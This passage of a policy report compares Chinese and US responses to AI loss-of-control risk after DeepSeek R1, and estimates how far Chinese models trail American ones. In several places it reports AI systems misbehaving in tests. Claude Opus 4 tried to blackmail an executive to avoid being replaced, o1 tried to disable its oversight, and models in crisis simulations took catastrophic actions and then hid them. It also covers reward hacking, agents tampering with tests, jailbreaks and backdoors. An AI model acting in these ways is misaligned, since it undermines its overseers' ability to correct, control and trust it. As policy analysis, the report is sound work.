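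The launch document also goes further than it needed to if China only wanted prestige. It calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for ways to curb the spread of dangerous models. France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier without discussing whether people could keep advanced AI under control. China could have joined them without mentioning human extinction. The wording more likely reflects the convictions of Yao, Xue and their colleagues, whom Singer and colleagues consider sincere, than the state's diplomatic aims.

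R1 had little to do with this. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Institute of Automation, showed a slide about a very similar network at the United Nations in September 2024, and rumors of a Chinese institute had circulated for months.

CnAISDA's members have done more than the association itself. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a plan for managing frontier risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it, using software from the British institute. An AI Frontiers article, written by the same people as the Carnegie paper, calls this a significant step but describes Chinese work on AI safety as far less mature than American work. The association may also lose its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in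 July 2025, would replace it as Beijing's main channel for AI diplomacy.

### Xi's speech to the Politburo

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures and then Xi speaks. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes the official summary as one of very few direct statements of Xi's views on AI.

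Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) devotes a small part of its account of Xi's speech to the dangers of AI. The first four of the account's six paragraphs cover science, chips, industry, data, money and talent. In the fifth, Xi says that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asks for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. He wants AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

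Xi did not name the risks, and "controllable" is ambiguous. Earlier in the same speech he called for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that foreigners cannot cut off. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Fu Ying's center, Tsinghua CISS, found no established Chinese definition of loss of control in AI. Writers usually treat it as the opposite of control, which leaves open who controls what. An official who asks for controllable AI may mean AI that people can control, chatbots that comply with censorship, or chips made in China.

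The choice of lecturer is a better clue. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo that day. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on a Shanghai conference three months later, he warned there that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The official summary of the briefing doesn't show whether he gave the Politburo the same warning, but it chose a lecturer who takes the danger seriously.

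Planning documents meant for Chinese officials had also begun to include AI. In February 2025, the government revised its National Emergency Response Plan for the first time in 20 years and listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo session on public security, Xi grouped AI with disaster prevention and food and drug safety. Few foreign diplomats read Chinese emergency plans, so these entries are hard to explain as an attempt to impress outsiders.

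They do not establish that anyone had loss of control in mind. In December 2024, a leading think tank with ties to the security services had published an essay on AI and national security. The essay warned against developing AI first and governing it later, but it also listed progressing more slowly than other countries as a danger, so its use of "AI safety" counts losing the race as a safety failure.

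### The framework and its off switch

Chinese officials have been most specific about loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by TC260, a technical standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China. The first version, from September 2024, already mentioned the extreme case of an AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. The second came out on September 15, 2025, with contributions from government bodies, universities, Alibaba and Huawei.

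According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), version 2.0 of the framework adds an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, with human control at the top. Under these principles, people should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". The framework also deals at length with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and includes the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models. Criminals could use such models to train malicious ones, and a flaw in one popular model could spread to everything built on it.

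An off switch is a reasonable precaution, but it only works if operators notice the trouble in time and the system doesn't interfere. In an article on the company commitments, Singer mentions that OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight mechanism in 5 percent of cases in one set of tests. DeepSeek can turn off its own servers, but that doesn't stop a copy of R1 running in another country. The framework's answer to flaws spreading from open models is for developers to assess them better, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

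The framework is not binding. Geopolitechs calls the first version a "toolbox" rather than hard law and likens the second to an instruction manual. Sheehan and Singer still think the framework matters, because China tends to turn such guidance into standards and regulations much faster than the United States. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for 24 standards, including future ones on loss of control. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, what they do and how widely people use them.

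Progress from guidance to standards has been uneven, however, and the standards have tended to leave out loss of control. In a February 2024 technical document, TC260 advised companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The document set no concrete tests for these dangers, and the first draft of the more authoritative national standard, that May, did not specify them at all, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that the final national standards of 2025 still dealt with current harms instead of frontier risks.

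The standards that Chinese companies and regulators drafted together kept tests of political reliability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions that a key body in the drafting had helped to write. One tests whether a model identifies democratization in Taiwan as "undermining national unity". Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December commitments contributed to the standards, which took effect in November 2025. The standards on labeling AI-generated content, which were also put into practice within months of being planned, do not address loss of control either.

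### Laws, plans and the texts of 2026

In March 2025, the standing committee of China's legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law later that year added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. It also reported that a standards body's guide to AI emergencies, the kind of system Xi had asked for in April, mentioned frontier risks only briefly. In October 2025, the Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, repeated Xi's list of laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines and called for carrying out AI+ in full.

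The slow pace may be partly because Chinese advisers consider the danger remote. In a long report on AI safety in late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that loss of control over artificial general intelligence is a real risk. It gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That position is coherent, and many people in Washington would agree with it. But rules and tests take years to develop, so a government that waits until the danger looks close may not have them ready.

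Some of the work became more concrete in 2026. On February 10, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark for AI models, adding tests for deception, self-awareness and loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls it the most comprehensive overhaul so far. TC260 published a research report on AI agents that recommended eight new standards. The report mostly covered everyday failures such as data leaks, but it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Beijing went further than research on a harm regulators could already see among the young, and banned AI partners for minors at around the same time, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

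Xi was more explicit in July 2026, when he first attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that fears superintelligence will kill everyone, and it chose its quotations to show that Beijing would cooperate. Even so, Xi named a danger that he had only implied in April 2025.

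He called for global governance in the same speech, to an international audience, which fits a diplomatic reading. In September, according to the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the AI regulator also flagged loss of control, and TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework shortly before Xi met President Trump. The framework's timing means little, because TC260 also published both earlier versions in September, during China's annual cybersecurity week.

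More official attention had not yet made models more reliably controllable. According to the same newsletter, Concordia AI's review of the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### DeepSeek's own safety work

DeepSeek published its most detailed safety results in September 2025, eight months after R1's release, with the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature*. According to Scientific American, the company added safety information in response to the journal's reviewers. The December commitments had called for DeepSeek to test its models before release and describe their limitations, but did not require it to publish the scores.

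Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. R1 did much worse under jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. China Media Project found in DeepSeek's technical papers that jailbreaks succeeded against DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

DeepSeek's answer is a "risk control system" around the model. It compares conversations with a list of risky keywords and has another model review those that match. Guo and colleagues report that R1 is much safer with the system in place. China Media Project was unconvinced, because its researchers got instructions for making drugs and explosives through DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running. The downloaded model also doesn't include the filter, so anyone who runs R1 privately has to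 build a substitute, which a person with bad intentions won't do.

DeepSeek's published tests did not check whether the model would deceive its operators or resist correction. Chinese scientists knew how to test for such behavior. In March 2025, a team with members from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute put 12 leading models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions without being asked to, then tried to cover them up, and the models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Models may behave differently when the stakes are real, but a company whose main achievement was a cheap way to improve reasoning had good reason to run similar tests.

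DeepSeek has rarely discussed AI risk in public. In November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the company, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He worried that AI would take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and wanted technology companies to help protect people from the consequences. The harm he described would come from AI that works well rather than from AI that humans cannot control.

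By October 2026, DeepSeek was at least working on a related technical problem. Concordia AI's newsletter that month covered how the company reduces reward hacking in agents, a problem its engineers had encountered while training R1. This work is useful for keeping AI under control, because an agent that games its instructions can do far more damage than a chatbot that does. It is also ordinary product development, which DeepSeek would have reason to do even if it gave no thought to loss of control, because customers don't want a coding agent that tampers with the tests instead of fixing the program.

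### Concern or diplomacy

| Text or body | On loss of control | Who acts on it | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, December 2024 | study "uncontrollable elements" in agents | 17 companies, with CAICT asking for reports | voluntary |
| CnAISDA, February 2025 | warning thresholds for existential risks | a network with no staff of its own | none |
| Emergency plan, February 2025 | AI safety listed as a risk, type unspecified | government agencies | none stated |
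| Xi's Politburo speech, April 2025 | AI should be "controllable" | ministries | none directly |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | final say for humans, off switches | TC260, sector regulators | none |
| National AI security standards, November 2025 | not a focus | companies, regulators | tests centered on political content |
| Cybersecurity Law revision, 2025 | a general clause on AI | regulators | nothing new |
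| CAICT benchmark, February 2026 | tests for deception and loss of control | CAICT | none stated |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | "forestall loss of control" | nobody named | none |

China Media Project interprets this record as diplomacy. It notes that China's 2017 national AI plan put the country's international standing first among the technology's benefits. An expert commentary published with Framework 2.0 said the document would "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. China Media Project expects strategy to take priority over safety when the two conflict, as they do over open-weight models. Local governments have often ignored safety rules when Beijing wanted growth, and AI+ gives them ambitious targets.

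Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 was mainly for use within China. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, where China instead presented a vague plan for spreading AI. The framework's predecessor had led to Chinese standards but no international agreement. They also suggest that China's leadership, which screens chatbots for disloyal answers, has its own reason to fear loss of control, because an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control.

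The two readings can both be true. A government can worry about a danger and also see that talking about it wins support abroad, especially while Washington is talking about it less. The evidence for real concern is strongest for scientists such as Yao and Zheng, who had little to gain at home by predicting disaster. It is fairly good for the standards bodies, which have repeatedly raised the subject in documents that few foreigners read. For the top leadership, the evidence is a handful of sentences, though they have become clearer over time.

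Supporters of either reading cannot point to a rule that would make a Chinese company delay a profitable model because it failed a test for loss of control. Beijing would have to give something up to impose such a rule, so the rule would be much better evidence of concern than another speech. Beijing could impose it without waiting for a national AI law. The Cyberspace Administration already audits chatbots' political answers and keeps a register of generative AI services, and it could add CAICT's existing tests for deception to its requirements.

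## Loss of control in Congress and US federal policy after DeepSeek

Three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Vance, 2025). The Trump administration kept that emphasis for the rest of the year, though it also ordered research on how to understand and control AI systems. Congress paid more attention to loss of control in the second half of 2025 than it had just after R1, and the change first appeared at a House hearing about beating China.

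### A speech and a new name

Vance complained in Paris that governments were too averse to risk, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he said the AI future would be won not "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He was describing the harm caution can do, but a rule that slows an industry may still be worth having if it prevents a disaster, so his argument works only for someone who already thinks the danger is small or distant. His remarks were not a response to DeepSeek alone, since the administration had chosen this policy before the markets fell.

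In early June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on commercial AI's potential while still evaluating systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie presented the move as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In an opinion article republished by the Harvard Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a shift away from reducing long-term risks toward speed and competitiveness.

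Both had a point. CAISI's staff kept their basic job of testing models with the companies that make them. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that month that the voluntary testing agreements covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and some kinds of cyberattack, which are dangers from people who misuse a model. A government laboratory could test for those dangers very well without ever checking whether a model deceives its developers or tries to avoid shutdown.

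### Control in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Its first sentence says the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated version from CNAS, a Washington security think tank. The White House's web page for the plan, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, calls it a "roadmap to win the race".

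The first recommendations in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived by AGORA) are about removing regulations. The plan praises Trump for revoking Biden's order and tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money. It also encourages companies to release open-weight models, partly for their influence abroad, but leaves the decision to the developer.

The same chapter has a section on "interpretability, control, and robustness", which acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behavior hard to predict. The White House told DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a program on these problems with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, including work on "AI control systems". Safety researchers use "AI control" for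 methods of preventing harm from a model that may be working against its operators, but the plan doesn't define the term, so DARPA could interpret it much more loosely.

The stated reason for the research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Tim Fist had made much the same argument for interpretability in his April testimony to Congress. The argument is a good way to get funding from people who care mainly about the race, but it directs attention to systems the government wants to use. A company could lose control of a model inside its own laboratory before any agency considered buying it.

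The plan's last part puts CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The risks it lists are again cyberattacks and weapons. CAISI must also examine foreign models for backdoors and "other malicious behavior". The White House again justified the testing by the race, reasoning that because America leads, the dangers in its models preview what its adversaries will soon have. The sections on control and testing do not call for measuring loss of control or require companies to submit models.

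The Insurance Journal opinion piece *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) objected that the plan ignored the systems that would be hardest to understand. AI policy specialists were more pleased. Legal researchers at LawAI welcomed the testing and the interpretability research. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also liked the DARPA program, but wanted it to cover problems that companies neglect, such as how several AI systems behave when they interact.

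Along with the race with China, doubt that artificial general intelligence is near helps explain why the White House left out loss of control. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea that such a system was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted by Transformer. An official who believes that has little reason to worry about losing control of one, whether or not China is close behind.

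### "Humanity against time"

On June 25, a month before the plan came out, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI had to lead. The committee had published its long report on DeepSeek in April. According to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by announcing "a new Cold War" and calling DeepSeek a weapon for authoritarian control.

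Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, then played a clip from *The Matrix*, a science fiction film in which the last humans fight what he described as a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control. He also said that China was making an all-out push for artificial general intelligence, which would "surveil and suppress us". These are different dangers, because an AI that spies on Americans for Beijing is still doing what its owners want. Krishnamoorthi's conclusion covered both, since he wanted no such system, American or Chinese, to be released until people knew it was safe. He was drafting an AGI Safety Act that would require these systems to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to humans.

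Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, separated the two dangers more clearly than any other witness. He told the committee that the United States was in two races: the familiar one with China for commercial, military and political advantage, and another toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He described the second as "humanity against time" because humans might lose control of what they built.

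Beall wanted to win the first race by deregulating at home and tightening chip controls. For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure "loss of control risk and weaponization risk". If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he thought the US government should hold narrow talks with China about limits that each side could verify. He also took China seriously as a rival, and when a member asked about DeepSeek, he said it "absolutely is our Sputnik moment".

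Clark made a similar case on behalf of Anthropic. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement". As an example of what could go wrong, he told the committee about a test in which Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read emails suggesting that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark stressed that this was an extreme test, that nobody had seen the behavior in ordinary use, and that models from every major AI company did similar things.

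He then used the example to argue about China, saying, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried, Clark said he shouldn't, because American companies look for such behavior and publish what they find. Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better, and he had reason not to, since publishing a problem doesn't fix it. Clark also claimed that Americans wouldn't know if Chinese models behaved this way, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run the same tests on them. He made a stronger point about hidden triggers, which he thought would take an Anthropic team a month to look for in a single model.

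Clark also overstated the contrast when he told Krishnamoorthi that DeepSeek did no safety work beyond making its models follow Party doctrine. R1's training had rewarded harmless answers too.

### What the members made of it

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, thought this was the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence that Congress had held, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Even if he was right, that may not mean much, since only four of the fourteen members who spoke raised the possibility of AI acting outside human control: Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Hawaii Democrat Jill Tokuda and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. The others asked mainly about chips, electricity, jobs, state laws and Chinese theft.

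Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, spoke about superintelligence without mentioning control. He expected that the first country to build it would become the superpower of the century, and wanted the United States to pursue it with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". He assumed that the country that built a superintelligence could also control it, which Beall doubted.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, called safety and speed "conflicting values" and asked how far safety would set the United States back in the race. Clark said there had been no trade-off so far. He compared AI to cars, which people are more willing to buy because they have airbags and seat belts. The comparison works for reliability, which customers will pay for, but less well for loss of control, because much of the harm could fall on people who aren't customers, and a company can't charge them for preventing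 it.

Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, gave Johnson the opposite answer. He said that too much attention to safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. He feared even more that Americans would hamper themselves by worrying about everything that might happen, and he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation going on" in China about the risks. Xi's April speech to the Politburo and the warnings of Chinese scientists show that Mahnken was wrong about China. The mistake matters because a legislator who believes that only Americans worry about the risks will think any American caution helps Beijing.

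Moran started from the position that American companies would win if the government got out of their way. But he understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and solve problems in ways people couldn't always control. He asked how America could use this ability while keeping it from China. Clark replied that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor, so Americans had to solve the safety problem "or else, you will lose the race". Beall called a system that can build its successors a "very clear red line", and Moran agreed.

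Tokuda asked the question that fit least well with the idea of an AI race. She asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, and she asked for written answers.

Little of this concern came from DeepSeek. Members mentioned the company when discussing user data, chips, copying and harmful answers. When they discussed losing control, they drew on Anthropic's experiments and a 1999 film. The Select Committee's April report had hardly mentioned the subject, and members would probably have said less about it in June if an American company had not just published evidence that its own model could act against the people in charge of it.

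The hearing also took place during a fight over state AI laws. In May, the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Abiri, its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Darin LaHood, the Illinois Republican behind the bill on government devices, asked the witnesses whether failing to pass the moratorium would hold the country back. Beall thought thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but wanted federal safeguards to replace them. Clark also preferred a federal law, but wanted to keep the option of state laws in case Congress did nothing. The moratorium did not become law.

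### Hawley's two bills

Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed in January to cut nearly all AI ties with China, introduced a very different bill on September 29 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a Department of Energy testing program for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The maximum fine for an organization in Hawley's January bill was $100 million.

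Loss of control comes first on the bill's list of incidents to test for. The definition has seven parts, any one of which is enough. An AI system meets it if the system:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend
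- subverts oversight or shutdown
- is otherwise unpredictable in a way that harms humanity

Some of these describe what Beall and Tokuda feared. Others are so broad that they would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. Testers would find "loss of control" in every model and have to decide for themselves which cases were serious. The bill partly makes up for this with a separate definition of "scheming behavior", which covers systems that deceive people by hiding their abilities or goals, or by trying to get around oversight.

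The bill bans releases only by developers who don't participate in the testing, so a company that cooperated could release a model that had done badly on every test. Its sponsors wanted evidence before setting up permanent oversight, so the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licenses, within 360 days of enactment. The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. These would extend to "potential nationalization", and few Republican proposals go that far.

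DeepSeek's R1 would have been exempt because its training used far less computing power than the bill's threshold. If R1 showed that clever engineering can replace computing power, the threshold did not account for this. The Energy Department could propose a different definition of the models to be tested, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, a slow process when companies find cheaper methods every few months.

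The text hardly mentions China, apart from a reference to foreign adversaries turning AI into a weapon. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Hawley blamed "Big Tech" for risks that were growing "unchecked and underreported". His two bills are consistent if he aimed to make technology companies answer to the country, first for helping a rival and then for building something they might not control. They would be hard to reconcile if he thought the race with China ruled out burdens on American companies, but he evidently did not.

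The September bill also closely resembles what Beall had asked for in June, including the classified tests and the pairing of loss of control with weaponization. The idea went from a witness's statement to a detailed bill within a few months, though the resemblance doesn't prove that the senators took it from him.

### Testing and legislation in 2026

CAISI released its first big publication under the Action Plan the day after Hawley introduced his bill. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and censorship. CAISI, which began as a safety institute, was now also measuring how American AI compared with China's. The security findings concerned outsiders who hijack or trick a model. Lutnick presented the results as proof that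 "American AI dominates".

Federal testing of American models still depended on the companies' consent. In June 2025, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had asked Clark whether the riskiest uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark thought it was too early because experts first had to agree on the tests, which he hoped they would do within a year. He also expected extremely powerful AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027, which left very little time to turn agreed tests into law. Mandatory testing was still a proposal in December 2026, when Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quoted Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist, who saw support in both parties for safety requirements, "possibly" including independent tests.

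By then, the House and Senate had dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most drastic came on September 23, when Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police AI companies (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced AI.

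Sanders had faced the race argument earlier in the year, when he appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reported, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. Bessent's definition excludes the threat of an American system that Americans can't control. Yet within days there were reports that he might lead official talks with China about AI.

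Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also called for a pause. She wanted a joint committee on AI safety, modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. In the House, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides rejected the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, and argued that only "safe, secure, and controllable AI" would deliver the benefits. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, doubted that any of it would work. He didn't think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies pay for campaigns and help write the rules.

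### How legislators use the race

| Legislator | Argument from competition with China | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar (R) | America must win a new Cold War | did not raise it at the June hearing |
| Torres (D) | the first country with superintelligence will set the rules | did not raise it at the June hearing |
| Johnson (R) | too much safety could cost the lead | wanted safety as well as speed |
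| Krishnamoorthi (D) | Chinese general intelligence would threaten Americans | safety requirements for all such systems |
| Moran (R) | China must not get AI that does its own research | a red line, later a safety caucus |
| Tokuda (D) | winning may not help if another country loses control | stronger oversight |
| Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | very little in their September bill | mandatory federal tests |
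| Sanders (I), Casar (D) | not their reason for acting | ban on superintelligence |

None of these legislators openly argued that the race was a reason to ignore loss of control. They differed in how they connected the two, and party membership explains little of the difference. Moolenaar and Torres came closest to dismissing the risk, treating advanced AI as something the winner would simply own. Johnson treated the race as a limit on how much the country could do about safety. Krishnamoorthi and Moran used it as a reason to act, and so did Tokuda in a way, since she worried that a failure in Beijing would not stay there.

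Some Democrats used the race to argue for other kinds of regulation. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat on the Select Committee, told a 2026 hearing that if American AI kept its lead, Americans would get to write the rules, and he gave protections for workers, utility bills and civil rights as examples. He may be right that a country that falls behind has less influence over the rules. But his approach, like Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work, requires somebody to be willing to give up part of the lead.

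The argument about China applies much more strongly to some proposals than to others. A month-long test would shorten the American lead by at most a month, and by less if the developer ran it alongside other work. A pause or a permanent ban could eliminate the lead if China carried on, which is the usual objection to Slotkin and Sanders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he would be open to a pause only if it were verifiable and included China. Supporters of a ban can answer the objection by getting Beijing to agree to one, or by persuading their colleagues that a superintelligence nobody controls would not benefit the country that built it.

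## How far Chinese models trail American ones

How much a safety test or a pause would hurt the United States depends on how large its lead is. Many people who called R1 a Sputnik moment believed the lead was nearly gone. Later estimates mostly range from about two to eight months, though some analysts give percentages that suggest almost no lead. The differences come largely from which tests people use and who chooses them.

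### The government's tests

CAISI's first comparison, which NIST published on September 30, 2025, tested DeepSeek's R1, a May update of R1 and the newer V3.1 against Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost all of the 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. DeepSeek had also lost its price advantage, since one American model performed about as well as V3.1 for 35 percent less on average.

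The gap in safeguards was much wider than the gap in ability. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The next evaluation, unlike that one, expressed the gap in months. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

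The method is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who gets 60 percent on a hard paper may be better than one who gets 80 percent on an easy paper. If enough students answer enough of the same questions, a statistician can work out both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

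probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, in this case from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so a field with more tests doesn't count for more.

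On the final scale, 200 points mean three times the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75 percent chance is odds of 3 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800:

(1260 − 800) ÷ 200 = 2.3

3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio is plausibly between 10 and 16.

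The gap in success rates depends on how hard the task is. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 58 percent of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 98 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than 2 percentage points, so a test made up of easy tasks makes the two models look equal.

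The individual results show some of this.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 (%) | V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71 | 32 |
| PortBench (not public) | rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 81 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and PhD-level science | 79 | 74 |
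| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 96 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100 | 97 |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 99 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96 | 96 |

To express the gap in months rather than points, CAISI looked for an American model about as good as V4 Pro. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The eight-month figure measures the age of the model DeepSeek had matched, not the time DeepSeek would need to match GPT-5.5, which depends on how fast each company improves.

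Using a single score also means assuming that a model is about equally strong in every field, but V4 Pro's performance varied. It tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but solved less than half as many hacking challenges. If CAISI had given mathematics and science more weight, the estimated lag would have been shorter.

### Why DeepSeek's figures gave two months

DeepSeek's own results suggest that V4 Pro is about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's scale, however, Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means its odds of solving a task are three times V4 Pro's.

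Both sets of results can be accurate, because DeepSeek chose the tests in its report, and V4 Pro did worse on several that the company left out. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

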